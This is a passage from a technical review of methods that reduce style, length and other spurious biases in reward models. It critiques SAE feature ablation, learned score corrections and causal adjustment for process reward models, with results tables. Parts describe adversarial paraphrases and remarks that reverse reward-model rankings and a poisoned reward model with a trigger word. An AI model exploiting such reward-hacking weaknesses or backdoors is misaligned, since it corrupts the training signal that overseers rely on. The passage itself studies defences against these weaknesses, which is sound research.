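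Sun and colleagues kept the ten highest-scoring features with a positive average difference, out of about 1.3 million in layers 0 to 9. When the edited model scores an answer, it encodes the hidden state at each ordinary token, sets the selected features to zero, decodes the result and passes it to the next layer. The ten features usually fall in three to five layers, and scoring takes 10 to 15 percent more computation. Finding the features takes a few minutes on four GPUs. By comparison, Wang and colleagues needed about 2,000 GPU-hours to compute weights for their training data, and then had to retrain the reward model.

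The strength-stability score measures how well a feature tracks Markdown but not whether it affects the reward. A feature could track bold type perfectly and have no effect on the reward, just as a direction can be perpendicular to the reward head. The 2024 experiments avoided this problem by ranking features by their effect on the reward.

The selected features respond to markup, though some also respond to symbols in code. One in layer 3 activates on the asterisks around bold phrases. One in layer 0 activates on any double asterisk, including Python's exponent operator. Another responds to the asterisks and dashes in multi-line code comments. The reward models' average accuracy on RM-Bench's code questions rose by 1.3 points after ablation, although ablating such features could have made the models worse at judging code.

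### Why the edits stop at layer 9

Sun and colleagues searched only the first ten of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers, because an SAE trained on the base model is useful only where the reward model's hidden states still resemble the base model's. To find these layers, they ran real user queries through the Skywork model and replaced its hidden states with SAE reconstructions at different layers. In layers 0 to 9, the mean squared error ranged from 0.00006 to 0.004, and 34 to 50 features were active on average. After layer 9, the error grew by orders of magnitude and the number of active features became erratic.

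Sun and colleagues attribute the larger errors in later layers to fine-tuning, which they think changes those layers most. But they also report that the errors on the reward model closely match those on the base model, so fine-tuning may not be the main cause. The errors may instead grow because hidden states tend to be larger in later layers, and this error measure increases with their size.

The restricted search also limits what they can conclude about where the network represents formatting. Most of the 100 highest-scoring features were in layers 1 to 3, but the search could not have found any beyond layer 9. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) provide better evidence in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*. They searched every layer of two reward models for individual neurons that correlate with length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold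 text or word overlap with the prompt. In most cases, these neurons were concentrated in the early layers.

The early layers probably detect the symbols, while later layers determine how much those symbols add to the score. If so, SteerRM makes the reward model less able to detect markup rather than removing its preference for it. That would be a disadvantage when a user asks for a table or a bulleted list, because the reward model needs to detect whether the answer contains one. Sun and colleagues did not report results on RewardBench 2, whose questions on precise instruction following might have revealed such a loss.

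### The error that reconstruction adds

Even if none of the ten features is active in an answer, SteerRM changes its score, because an SAE never reproduces a hidden state exactly. If e is the reconstruction error, then h = D(z) + e, and SteerRM passes on

h' = h − e − Σ z_j v_j,

where the sum runs over the selected features and v_j is the direction that feature j writes. Only the sum has anything to do with formatting.

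Sun and colleagues measured how much reconstruction changes the Skywork model's score when no feature is switched off. The average change was between 0.65 and 1.14 points, depending on the layer. A change of this size could easily reverse a close comparison unless both answers' scores shift by the same amount. They did not report how accurately the model ranks answers after reconstruction alone.

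Adding e back, so that h' = h − Σ z_j v_j, would avoid this side effect. An answer that activated none of the selected features would then keep exactly its original score. Sun and colleagues prefer the full reconstruction because it keeps the edited state among those the SAE can represent.

### Results on RM-Bench

The table shows the percentage accuracy of the six Llama-based reward models before and after the edit. The last column is the change in average accuracy across the three splits, in percentage points.

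| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 88.9 → 83.9 | 74.9 → 74.1 | 47.3 → 56.5 | +1.2 |
| QRM | 87.8 → 81.1 | 73.4 → 71.2 | 47.5 → 54.9 | −0.4 |
| URM | 83.9 → 78.3 | 73.7 → 73.0 | 53.7 → 61.0 | +0.3 |
| AllenAI, from the base model | 85.5 → 81.3 | 73.3 → 71.8 | 51.0 → 54.4 | −0.7 |
| AllenAI, from the chat model | 90.7 → 87.1 | 75.8 → 75.1 | 43.8 → 50.1 | +0.7 |
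| Tulu 3 | 91.9 → 86.4 | 73.8 → 73.6 | 33.9 → 44.2 | +1.6 |

Hard accuracy rose by 7.3 points on average, while Easy accuracy fell by 5.1 and Normal by 1.0. Overall accuracy rose by less than half a point. The edit therefore made the models less dependent on style but had little effect on how well they distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The six models are not fully independent, since QRM and URM were both developed from Skywork models.

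Before the edit, Easy accuracy was on average 42 points higher than Hard accuracy, and afterward it was still about 30 points higher. One reason is that RM-Bench also varies length, which the edit did not target. Liu and colleagues, who built the benchmark, combine three kinds of comparison in the Hard split. One compares a concise right answer with a detailed wrong answer, both in plain text. The Markdown comparisons also involve differences in length. In the safety questions, for example, right answers average 172 tokens in detailed plain text and 385 in Markdown.

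A gain on the Hard split can therefore come from a weaker preference for length, for formatting or for both. Wang and colleagues found that the training weights behind their 14-point gain correlated with differences in length. Among pairs of similar length, those weights had almost no correlation with headings or lists. A formatting effect is more likely for Sun and colleagues because of their contrast pairs, but Sun and colleagues did not report the three Hard comparisons separately.

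A simple length penalty gives similar results without access to the reward model's internals. Shinoda and colleagues subtracted one point per 1,000 characters from the scores of two other reward models. In the Llama 3-based FsfairX, Hard accuracy rose by 9.7 points, Easy fell by 6.0 and overall accuracy rose by 1.7. In a Gemma-based model, Hard rose by 5.6, Easy fell by 2.7 and overall accuracy rose by 1.0. These reward models differ from those in the SteerRM tests, so the results don't establish which method is better, but SteerRM's average gain on RM-Bench is no larger than what a much simpler correction can achieve. Sparse features would be more useful for cues that are harder to measure than length.

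### A different base model and a politeness test

Sun and colleagues repeated the procedure on a 2-billion-parameter reward model based on Gemma 2, using a public set of SAEs called Gemma Scope. Hard accuracy rose from 39.1 to 44.8 percent, Easy fell from 87.6 to 83.3, and Normal was almost unchanged at 68.1. The pattern resembles the Llama results, so the method does not depend on one family of models, but it does require suitable SAEs for the reward model's base model.

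The researchers also tested politeness. They took 200 math and code comparisons in plain text and had GPT-4.1 mini add phrases such as "glad to help" to the wrong answers. This reduced the Skywork model's accuracy from 65.5 to 61.0 percent. They then used new contrast pairs to find politeness features, and switching those features off raised accuracy on the altered comparisons to 66.0 percent.

The improvement is a net ten comparisons out of 200. Polite phrases were added only to the wrong answers, so a model that had started to penalize politeness would also do well on this test. Adding the same phrases to the right answers would have revealed that problem. Sun and colleagues also did not run the edited model on the original comparisons, which would have shown whether the edit changed accuracy without the added politeness.

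### Using one model's features in another

If related reward models represent formatting in the same way, a developer could find the features once and switch them off in all the models. Sun and colleagues tested this by taking the ten features they had found in the Skywork model and switching them off in the other five Llama-based models.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
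| QRM | 87.8 → 75.9 | 73.4 → 70.0 | 47.5 → 56.1 | −2.2 |
| URM | 83.9 → 72.7 | 73.7 → 72.6 | 53.7 → 67.9 | +0.6 |
| AllenAI, from the base model | 85.5 → 72.4 | 73.3 → 70.1 | 51.0 → 52.3 | −5.0 |
| AllenAI, from the chat model | 90.7 → 75.9 | 75.8 → 75.7 | 43.8 → 52.0 | −2.2 |
| Tulu 3 | 91.9 → 54.2 | 73.8 → 63.4 | 33.9 → 62.3 | −6.5 |

Sun and colleagues emphasize that Hard accuracy rose in every model, by as much as 28.4 points in Tulu 3. But Easy accuracy in Tulu 3 fell by 37.7 points, and the model became more accurate when style favored the wrong answer than when it favored the right one. Accuracy on the Normal split, where both answers have the same style, fell by 10.4 points, so the edit also damaged the model's ability to judge content. Overall accuracy fell by an average of 3.1 points across the five models, whereas it had risen by 0.3 points when each model used its own features.

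These results also cast doubt on the claim that formatting features are shared across models. If the five models represented formatting just as Skywork does, each model's own search should have found nearly the same ten features, and switching off those features should have had similar effects to switching off the ones borrowed from Skywork. But in URM, a fine-tuned version of Skywork, switching off the borrowed features changed Easy and Hard accuracy about twice as much as switching off URM's own. Either the searches selected different features, or the borrowed ones were spread over more layers and added more reconstruction error. Developers using this method should therefore run a separate search on each reward model.

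### How much the choice of features matters

Sun and colleagues also varied the data they used to find the features in the Skywork model. The table gives the resulting changes in accuracy in percentage points. The last row uses Markdown and plain-text pairs from RM-Bench itself.

| Pairs used | Features shared with the default ten | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 synthetic | 3 | −8.1 | −4.6 | +0.8 | −3.9 |
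| 100 synthetic | 6 | −0.9 | +0.2 | +1.4 | +0.3 |
| 500 synthetic (default) | 10 | −5.0 | −0.8 | +9.2 | +1.2 |
| 1,000 synthetic | 9 | −4.7 | −0.9 | +6.8 | +0.5 |
| 500 from RM-Bench | 7 | −6.9 | −0.5 | +13.2 | +2.0 |

The table does not support the paper's conclusion that 100 pairs are enough for results comparable to the default. With 100 pairs, Hard accuracy rose by only 1.4 points, compared with 9.2 for the default. Going from 500 to 1,000 pairs replaced only one of the ten features but reduced the Hard gain by 2.4 points. A few features apparently account for much of the effect, and the ranking does not reliably select them.

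The RM-Bench pairs gave the largest gain. With them, Sun and colleagues could choose features that respond to the formatting in the test itself, though the pairs did not show which answers were correct. Wang and colleagues consider the result from these pairs the fairer comparison with their own method, which also uses RM-Bench to decide what to change. The figures from synthetic pairs are a better guide to how the edit will perform on new data.

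Sun and colleagues did not test ten randomly chosen features or measure accuracy after reconstruction alone, but the table also partly makes up for these missing controls. The edit based on 100 pairs also reconstructs hidden states, and it barely changed accuracy on any split. Reconstruction error is therefore unlikely to explain the 9.2-point gain, unless that edit involved far fewer layers. The edit based on 50 pairs made the model less accurate overall, so switching off any ten features that respond somewhat to Markdown is not enough to produce the gain. A random-feature control would still be useful, because both edits share some features with the default.

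The number of features switched off matters less. Sun and colleagues tried between 5 and 50 in the Skywork model. As the number grew, Easy and Hard accuracy moved closer together, while Normal accuracy stayed between 74.0 and 74.9 percent. Overall accuracy peaked at about 72.1 percent with 30 features, compared with 71.5 percent with 10. The stable Normal accuracy is good evidence that these edits remove a response to style without much damage to the model's judgment of content.

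All of these tests use fixed pairs of answers. Sun and colleagues did not use SteerRM to choose among a policy's answers or to train a policy.

### Whether sparse features are necessary

Sun and colleagues call sparse decomposition "a prerequisite for effective debiasing". They base this on a comparison with a simpler edit that uses the same contrast pairs but no SAE. For each edited layer, they computed the average difference between the hidden states of the Markdown and plain versions, d, and subtracted it from every hidden state:

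h' = h − d.

This edit reduced overall accuracy in all six reward models to between 47.6 and 59.5 percent, where guessing would give 50 percent. The paper attributes the drop to entanglement, meaning that the average difference also contains information about quality.

The simpler edit subtracts the same vector from every answer, regardless of how much formatting the answer contains, so it is not a projection. Suppose one coordinate measures formatting, with Markdown answers at 1 and plain answers at 0. The average difference is 1, so subtracting it moves the Markdown answers to 0 and the plain ones to −1, which leaves the gap between them unchanged. Projecting out the direction would put both at 0.

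At the last hidden state, the constant shift would not affect rankings, because the new score would be w·h − w·d and every answer's score would change by the same amount. In earlier layers, the shift can do damage because the later layers are nonlinear and now receive hidden states unlike any in their training. The damage can also accumulate, because each layer adds its output to the hidden state it receives. Much of a shift made at layer 1 is therefore still present at layer 2, where the method subtracts another full difference. After three such layers, the plain answer in the example could be at −3.

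The results are consistent with a large overcorrection. The Skywork model's Easy accuracy fell from 88.9 to 20.8 percent, while its Hard accuracy rose from 47.3 to 81.5 percent. The model seems to have gained a preference for plain answers, rather than just losing its preference for formatting. URM showed almost the same reversal. The other four models showed no such clear pattern and mostly performed close to chance.

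Shinoda and colleagues tested another correction that estimates how the score varies with length and subtracts that estimate, without changing any hidden states. This correction helps distinguish a reversed preference from damaged judgment.

| Reward model and edit | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, unedited | 88.9 | 74.9 | 47.3 |
| Skywork, constant shift | 20.8 | 54.0 | 81.5 |
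| FsfairX, unedited | 88.4 | 75.7 | 49.8 |
| FsfairX, length correction | 59.6 | 74.1 | 80.1 |

Each edit reversed its model's preference for style. FsfairX kept nearly all of its Normal accuracy, but Skywork lost 21 points, so the constant shift also removed most of Skywork's ability to judge content. Entanglement may have contributed, but an excessive shift could have caused both the reversal and the lost accuracy. A fair test would project the average difference out of the same layers and adjust the edit strength. Sun and colleagues did not try this, although projection had already worked at the last hidden state for length and hedging.

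Other comparisons of sparse and ordinary edits give mixed results. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) compares them across 18 combinations of reward model, dataset and type of altered input, using examples where small changes to the text had reversed a correct ranking. In 16 combinations, suppressing SAE features restored more correct rankings than steering along a direction in the ordinary hidden states. But the sparse edit left the model with the higher RewardBench 2 score in only 10. In one case, it reduced a 4-billion-parameter Skywork model's score from 83.0 to 59.6, while the ordinary edit left it at 82.9.

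Shinoda and colleagues edited individual neurons without an SAE, replacing their activations with typical values. This had smaller side effects than SteerRM but also smaller benefits. Hard accuracy rose by 1.9 points in the Gemma-based model and fell by 0.8 in FsfairX, while Easy accuracy changed by no more than half a point in either. Individual neurons may respond to too many different things to isolate a cue, which is the problem that SAEs are meant to solve.

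*BiasReducer* provides the clearest evidence that sparse features aren't strictly necessary. Liu and colleagues trained an SAE-style network with one coordinate assigned to each cue, then compared two directions for editing the reward head: the direction the coordinate contributes when the decoder rebuilds a hidden state, and the covariance direction that *BiasReducer* normally uses. On RM-Bench Hard, the coordinate's direction raised accuracy by an average of 0.5 points, and the covariance direction raised it by 6.2. On Arena-StyleConflict, which is built from human preference data, the gains were 0.4 and 15.7 points, respectively.

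In that experiment, the sparse coordinate was useful for measuring the cue, but the direction it writes was a poor choice for removing the cue. This is probably because a cue such as length affects many parts of the last hidden state, and the coordinate writes only one of them. The covariance direction includes everything that varies with the cue. SteerRM's results do not conflict with these, because it edits much earlier layers, where a heading or a bold phrase may still correspond to just a few features.

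## Sparse-feature corrections for altered inputs and for mathematical steps

Researchers can start from a reward model's mistakes, as *HARVE* does, rather than from a named cue, as SteerRM does, and then look for the SAE features that accompany those mistakes. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* looks for features that accompany ranking reversals caused by small changes in wording. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) looks for features that accompany wrong steps that get high scores in mathematical solutions.

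### Rankings that reverse when the wording changes

A reward model shows preference instability when an alteration reverses its ranking of two responses, although people would still prefer the same one. If y_w is the better response, y_l the worse one, and a prime marks the altered version, then

r(x, y_w) > r(x, y_l), but r(x′, y_w′) < r(x′, y_l′).

The researchers altered inputs in three ways. The first repeatedly rewords each response where its score is most sensitive to the wording, until the ranking reverses. The second adds a warning to the better response and an endorsement to the worse one. The third puts a trigger word in the prompt, which works only if someone has poisoned the reward model's training data.

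The tests of altered inputs covered two Skywork reward models, the safety-trained Beaver-7B, and a deliberately poisoned 7-billion-parameter model. On 2,312 harmlessness pairs from the Anthropic HH dataset, paraphrasing reversed 31 to 53 percent of the rankings that a model had got right, and attached remarks reversed 27 to 76 percent. The trigger word reversed 92.5 percent of the poisoned model's correct rankings.

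Remarks attached to an answer don't fit the definition very well. Ending a correct answer with a false warning about that answer makes it worse, and some people might then prefer the other answer.

### Suppressing the features that shift

The first remedy, Feature Steering, looks for SAE features that become more active when the text changes. The researchers trained SAEs with 16,384 features on each reward model and ranked the features at layer 12 by

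shift_j = average z_j over altered responses − average z_j over the originals.

They took the 200 features with the largest increase and rescaled their activations:

h′ = D(z) + (η − 1) Σ z_j v_j.

Setting η to 0 switches the features off, as SteerRM does, and setting it to −1 reverses their contribution. The main results use η = −0.001, which is practically the same as switching the features off, so the main difference from SteerRM in these results is how the features are chosen. The ranking again does not account for whether a feature affects the score.

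### Adding a learned term to the score

Residual Correction leaves the hidden states alone and adds a term to the score:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x, y), with c(x, y) = a·z(x, y) + b.

Here z(x, y) is the vector of each SAE feature's average activation over the response, and training sets the weights a and the constant b. This correction resembles Papadatos and Freedman's sycophancy penalty, which also uses the hidden states only to adjust the score.

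Training minimizes two terms. For each altered pair, the loss is

max(0, 1 − [Δr + Δc]),

where Δ means the better response's value minus the worse one's. Suppose the worse response leads by 0.6, so Δr = −0.6. A Δc above 0.6 restores the right ranking, but the loss only reaches zero at 1.6, when the better response leads by a full point. For each unaltered pair, the loss is 0.05 times the sum of the two squared corrections, which keeps c small on ordinary text.

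### Error rates on altered and unaltered pairs

The table gives the percentage of test pairs from Anthropic HH that each edited model ranked wrongly, with altered pairs first and unaltered pairs second. Without an edit, these figures would be 100 and 0, because the researchers kept only pairs that the unedited model ranked correctly before the alteration and wrongly after it. An edit can therefore only add errors on the unaltered pairs, and the test does not measure whether it fixes mistakes the model made before any alteration.

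| Reward model | Alteration | Raw steering | Feature Steering | Residual Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-8B | Paraphrase | 92.0 / 6.8 | 70.5 / 14.2 | 79.5 / 6.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | Remarks | 89.7 / 13.5 | 74.8 / 16.1 | 18.7 / 3.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-4B | Paraphrase | 71.4 / 20.2 | 56.0 / 23.2 | 66.7 / 6.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-4B | Remarks | 59.2 / 52.4 | 39.5 / 25.2 | 4.8 / 6.1 |
| Beaver-7B | Paraphrase | 80.6 / 7.7 | 74.5 / 7.7 | 34.7 / 14.8 |
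| Beaver-7B | Remarks | 97.9 / 10.4 | 60.7 / 8.6 | 0.0 / 13.2 |
| Poisoned-7B | Paraphrase | 68.4 / 8.2 | 64.6 / 15.2 | 73.4 / 1.9 |
| Poisoned-7B | Remarks | 78.1 / 5.8 | 49.6 / 17.5 | 8.0 / 4.4 |
| Poisoned-7B | Trigger word | 99.2 / 1.9 | 4.9 / 4.4 | 78.7 / 2.3 |

Residual Correction works very well against attached remarks, and Feature Steering almost completely removes the trigger word's effect. Neither method helps much against paraphrasing, and every model except Beaver-7B still gets most paraphrased pairs wrong.

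Residual Correction probably fails on the trigger word because the word is in the prompt, which both responses share. A feature that responds to the trigger is about equally active for both, so its contribution to c cancels out. Feature Steering removes that feature before the later layers can use it to reverse the ranking.

The correction's success against added warnings may be partly overcorrection. In both training and testing, the warning always goes on the better response, so a correction that rewards warnings would do well. After the correction, Beaver-7B misranked 13.2 percent of the unaltered pairs but none of the altered ones. Cancelling the effect of the warnings should at best make the altered pairs as easy as the originals, so the corrected model apparently rewards the warnings. Attaching some warnings to the worse response would have tested this.

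A control using 200 randomly chosen features on the poisoned model shows in which cases Feature Steering depends on finding the right features. The error rates on the altered pairs were as follows:

| Alteration | Random features (%) | Selected features (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 65.2 | 64.6 |
| Remarks | 73.0 | 49.6 |
| Trigger word | 85.9 | 4.9 |

The choice of features made no difference for paraphrases. The rewording stops as soon as the ranking reverses, so many of these pairs probably have nearly equal scores, and almost any change in the scores will restore the original ranking for some of them. The 35 percent that Feature Steering recovered in this model is therefore not evidence that it found features responsible for the instability.

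Residual Correction did better on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, than on Anthropic HH. Averaged over the four models, its error rate was 33 percent on paraphrased pairs, compared with 64 percent on Anthropic HH, and 4 percent on pairs with remarks, compared with 8 percent. It also cut the trigger word's error rate to 8.5 percent. But the better answers in this test are the dataset's reference answers and the worse ones come from language models, so the correction may have learned to tell the two kinds of writing apart. Some test sets are also very small, and Beaver-7B's paraphrase result is based on about 28 pairs.

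### Whether raw hidden states would do as well

Raw steering subtracts five times the average difference between altered and original hidden states from the hidden states of every response. This is a constant shift, like the one SteerRM outperformed, so its poor results are again weak evidence about how well a projection could work.

Training Residual Correction on raw hidden states instead of SAE features gives a fairer comparison. With raw hidden states, the poisoned model still got 25.1 percent of the pairs with remarks wrong, compared with 8.0 percent with SAE features. The gap was smaller for paraphrases (81.4 against 73.4 percent) and for the trigger word (86.0 against 78.7 percent). SAE features therefore help, though training on raw hidden states already fixes three-quarters of the errors on pairs with remarks.

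The SAE's advantage might come from its encoder's nonlinearity rather than from sparsity. Both versions average over the tokens of a response, but the encoder first sets negative values to zero. If a coordinate is +1 at one token and −1 at another, the raw average is 0, while the average after that step is 0.5. A short remark in a long response can therefore show up in the SAE average but not in the raw one. A wide layer with random weights would have the same property, so comparing the SAE against one would show how much the learned features add.

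### New wording and new kinds of alteration

For the table, the researchers tested each edit on the kind of alteration they had fitted it to. They also tested the edits for Skywork-Llama-8B on new wording. With new remarks in the style of an editor's or reviewer's note, Residual Correction's error rate rose from 18.7 to 31.3 percent, still much lower than with no edit. With paraphrases written by Claude instead of GPT-4o, Residual Correction and Feature Steering each left 82.2 percent of pairs wrong.

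The new remarks still attach criticism to the better response and praise to the worse one, so a correction that rewards criticism would also pass this test. The researchers left testing edits on kinds of alteration missing from their fitting data to future work. In the poisoned model, they fitted single edits to a mixture of all three kinds of alteration. On Anthropic HH, Feature Steering then left 22.0 percent of altered pairs wrong, while Residual Correction left 82.9 percent wrong. A developer who doesn't know which alteration to expect would have reason to prefer Feature Steering, at least where trigger words are a concern.

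### Correcting the scores of individual steps

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, and developers often use it to guide a search. In beam search, the policy proposes several next steps for each partial solution, the process reward model scores them, and the search keeps only the few that score highest. A wrong step with a high score can therefore push correct solutions out of the search. Song and colleagues give the example of a step that scored 0.973 even though it required x to be both at least 5 and at most −5, which is impossible.

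Their method, Causal Reward Adjustment, begins with an SAE for every layer of the process reward model. They trained these on 18,000 solutions with more than 190,000 steps. They then labeled steps as wrongly rewarded (mathematically wrong but with a high score) or normal (everything else) and computed a t-statistic for each feature:

t_j = (μ₁ − μ₀) / √(σ₁²/n₁ + σ₀²/n₀).

Here μ, σ² and n are the mean, variance and count for each group of steps, with 1 marking the wrongly rewarded steps and 0 the normal ones. Features with a t-statistic above 4 or below −4 count as sources of the error.

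That threshold lets some unrelated features pass by chance because so many are tested. Math-Shepherd, one of the two process reward models, has 32 layers with 32,768 SAE features each, or about a million in total. Even if none of them were related to wrongly rewarded steps, roughly 65 would pass.

The features are also hardly sparse. According to the appendix of the 2025 preprint of *Causal Reward Adjustment*, the SAE for layer 16 of Math-Shepherd still used about 3,600 features per token at the end of training, though the hidden state has only 4,096 numbers. SteerRM's SAEs used only a few dozen, which makes it much more plausible that each feature stands for something a person could name.

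The labels may also be unreliable. The same appendix presents two more solutions as containing wrongly rewarded steps that make the result wrong, but both solutions, as printed, reach the right answers (2√5 and −256). The text also describes a sign error in the second solution that the printed version doesn't contain.

Once they have the features, Song and colleagues average the score over the values a feature might take:

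R_adj(x) = Σ_z R(x; feature set to z) · P(z).

In the simplest case, a feature is either on or off. Suppose a step would score 0.9 with the feature on and 0.5 with it off, and the feature is on in 30 percent of all steps. The adjusted score is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.62, whether or not the feature was on in this step. In practice, the researchers divide the feature's activations into ranges, set the feature to the midpoint of each range in turn, and run the rest of the network each time.

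Replacing a feature's value with its average differs less from switching the feature off than the formula suggests. If the score depended linearly on the feature's value z, as s + kz, averaging would give s + k·(average z) and switching the feature off would give s. These scores differ by the same constant for every step, so both methods would rank the steps identically. Any advantage of averaging must therefore come from the nonlinear layers, and Song and colleagues did not compare the two methods.

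### Accuracy under search

Song and colleagues used beam search with three policies on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of competition problems. The search kept four partial solutions at a time. The table shows the percentage of problems solved before and after the adjustment.

| Policy | Process reward model | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Math-Shepherd | 40.1 → 43.7 | 55.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 46.6 → 48.6 | 60.9 → 62.3 |
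| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Math-Shepherd | 77.0 → 80.3 | 96.8 → 97.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 78.1 → 80.6 | 96.5 → 97.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Math-Shepherd | 48.3 → 51.7 | 78.1 → 80.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 53.9 → 56.4 | 80.1 → 82.1 |

Accuracy rose in all twelve settings, by an average of 2.9 points on MATH and 1.6 on GSM8K. This is more useful evidence than most benchmark results for edited reward models, because it measures whether the selected solution is right, and a model can't improve on that merely by developing the opposite bias. The gains are modest, though, and have no error bars. For the two smaller policies on MATH, replacing Math-Shepherd with the unedited Qwen model helped more than adjusting Math-Shepherd did.

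The results don't show whether the adjustment helps more in a wider search. The preprint reports almost the same average gains with two partial solutions as with four, and accuracy before the adjustment was also nearly the same. Testing whether wrongly rewarded steps reduce accuracy more in a wider search would require a much larger range than two to four.

As a control, Song and colleagues adjusted randomly chosen features with the same procedure, and scores barely changed. Adjusting the selected features lowered the scores of wrongly rewarded steps by about 0.04 on average and had little effect on normal steps. The control also suggests that reconstruction error is small here, but it tested only scores. They did not run a search guided by randomly adjusted features, which would have shown directly how much of the 2.9-point gain depends on which features were selected.

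The average drop of 0.04 is small next to a score of 0.973, but individual scores may change much more. In one search shown in the preprint, a wrong step's score fell from 0.813 to 0.618, and the search then found the right answer.

### Whether the feature is a confounder

The word "causal" in the method's name refers to backdoor adjustment, a standard way to estimate an effect when a third variable, called a confounder, influences both the supposed cause and the outcome. For example, severely ill patients may be more likely to get a drug and also less likely to recover. Comparing treated and untreated patients would then make the drug look worse than it is. The remedy is to compare patients of equal severity and average over the levels of severity:

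E[Y | do(X = x)] = Σ_z E[Y | X = x, Z = z] · P(Z = z).

Song and colleagues argue that a feature such as style or step length (Z) confounds the relationship between the reasoning (X) and its score (Y), because it influences both how the policy writes and how annotators label.

But the Z they adjust for is an SAE feature, which the network computes from the text X, so it lies between the text and the score in the causal order. Adjusting for severity works because some severely ill patients get the drug and others don't. A given text always produces the same activation, so we can't estimate E[Y | X = x, Z = z] from the data for any other z. Song and colleagues instead edit the activation and record the score, which measures how the network responds to an artificial hidden state.

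Once a process reward model is trained, its score is also a fixed function of the text. Setting the text to x gives the original score, R(x), so there is no confounding left to remove.

One could defend the argument by taking Z to be a writing habit that shaped both the solutions and the labels in the training data. Such a habit could be a real confounder, but adjusting for it would mean working with those labels. The explanation about annotators also fits Math-Shepherd poorly, because its training labels come from an automatic procedure that grades a step by whether continuations from it reach the right answer. These labels can be wrong, for instance when a continuation recovers from an error, but they don't reflect anyone's stylistic preferences.

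The edit blocks one route from the text to the score, so it can still help if that route carries mostly misleading information. The projections at the last hidden state depend on the same condition, which the formula doesn't guarantee.

Two studies provide some direct evidence on whether style misleads these two models. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) found that rephrasing or padding a solution changed the Qwen model's score by less than 0.1 in the vast majority of cases. But the model often failed to lower the score when a solution was paired with an unrelated question. *EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) found that inserting redundant steps raised the same model's score by more than 10 percent in 47.6 percent of solutions. Math-Shepherd was most sensitive to the order of the steps.

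The two findings about padding may reflect different ways of combining step scores. Tiwari and colleagues took the lowest step score, which an extra step can't raise unless it changes how the model scores the others. An average is easier to raise. If four steps average 0.6, adding a restatement that scores 0.9 raises the average to 0.66. An overlooked mismatch with the question doesn't look much like a stylistic feature that averaging could remove, and neither does a dependence on step order.

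### Features that track finished solutions

The t-test finds features that differ between two groups of steps, but the groups may differ in more than the error. Wrong steps probably come more often from hard problems. Wrongly rewarded steps also have high scores by definition, while the scores of normal steps vary. Some of the selected features could therefore represent difficult geometry, or anything that generally raises the score.

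Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, had this problem when they compared 1,000 high-reward solutions with 1,000 low-reward ones. They trained an SAE on the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B and kept the features that best separated the two groups. The groups formed clean clusters on those features, with a silhouette score of 0.79 (1 means perfectly separate and 0 means overlapping). The score was 0.005 on all the features together.

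The high-reward solutions were more likely to be finished, which could explain why the selected features seemed to identify good reasoning. Ninety-nine percent of the high-reward solutions contained a boxed final answer, compared with 69 percent of the low-reward ones, and their median length was 1,211 words, compared with 453. A classifier that used only length, whether there was a boxed answer, and whether the reasoning section was properly closed separated the groups with an AUC of 0.70. A classifier based on the words in the text reached 0.75 to 0.83.

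Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the separation mostly reflects completeness. This may be a little too strong, because the AUC was 0.70 ± 0.20, and removing digits and answer formatting barely weakened the word-based classifier. Wording unrelated to completeness may also have distinguished the groups. Either way, the contrast didn't isolate reasoning quality. A general-purpose SAE contained no feature that met their selection threshold, so the clean clusters also depend heavily on using the same 2,000 solutions to train the SAE, choose the features and measure the separation.

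Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, give a reason to expect SAE features to track recurring words instead of reasoning. An SAE's sparsity penalty is smaller for representing a recurring word than for representing a property that takes many forms. They selected features that were more active on reasoning than on ordinary text, then inserted a few of the words most associated with each feature into ordinary text. This activated between 45 and 90 percent of the features, depending on the model, layer and dataset. They examined 248 of the rest, and none met their strict definition of a reasoning feature. The study examines language models and does not switch any features off, so it doesn't show that Causal Reward Adjustment picked the wrong ones.

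This tendency to capture recurring words helps with some cues. An SAE can represent a trigger word or a pair of asterisks with few features, whereas a persuasive but invalid argument can take many forms. For mathematical steps, a better contrast would compare wrong and right steps that have the same score and continue the same partial solution, so that topic, difficulty and score could not explain the difference between the groups.

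## Keeping the cue out, or making it removable, when the reward model is trained

Edits to a finished reward model have to work with the hidden states that training produced, where a cue and real quality may share a direction. Researchers can instead change the training so that the cue stays out of the score or is confined to a part of the model that is easy to switch off. This takes preference data and a full training run, but researchers have tested these methods by training a policy more often than they have tested edits that way.

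### Making the score independent of the cue

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, start from counterfactual invariance, under which a response's reward would stay the same if the cue were different. Training for this directly would require versions of a response that differ only in the cue, such as the same answer at half the length, and these are hard to write. They instead enforce a weaker condition implied by invariance, that the score is statistically independent of the cue.

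They sort the training responses into bins by the amount of the cue and minimize

−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) + λ Σ MMD(P_m(r), P_m′(r)),

where the sum runs over pairs of bins and P_m(r) is the distribution of scores in bin m. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the largest gap between two groups' averages over a broad class of functions. It is stricter than equalizing average scores, because two groups with the same average can still differ in how their scores are spread.

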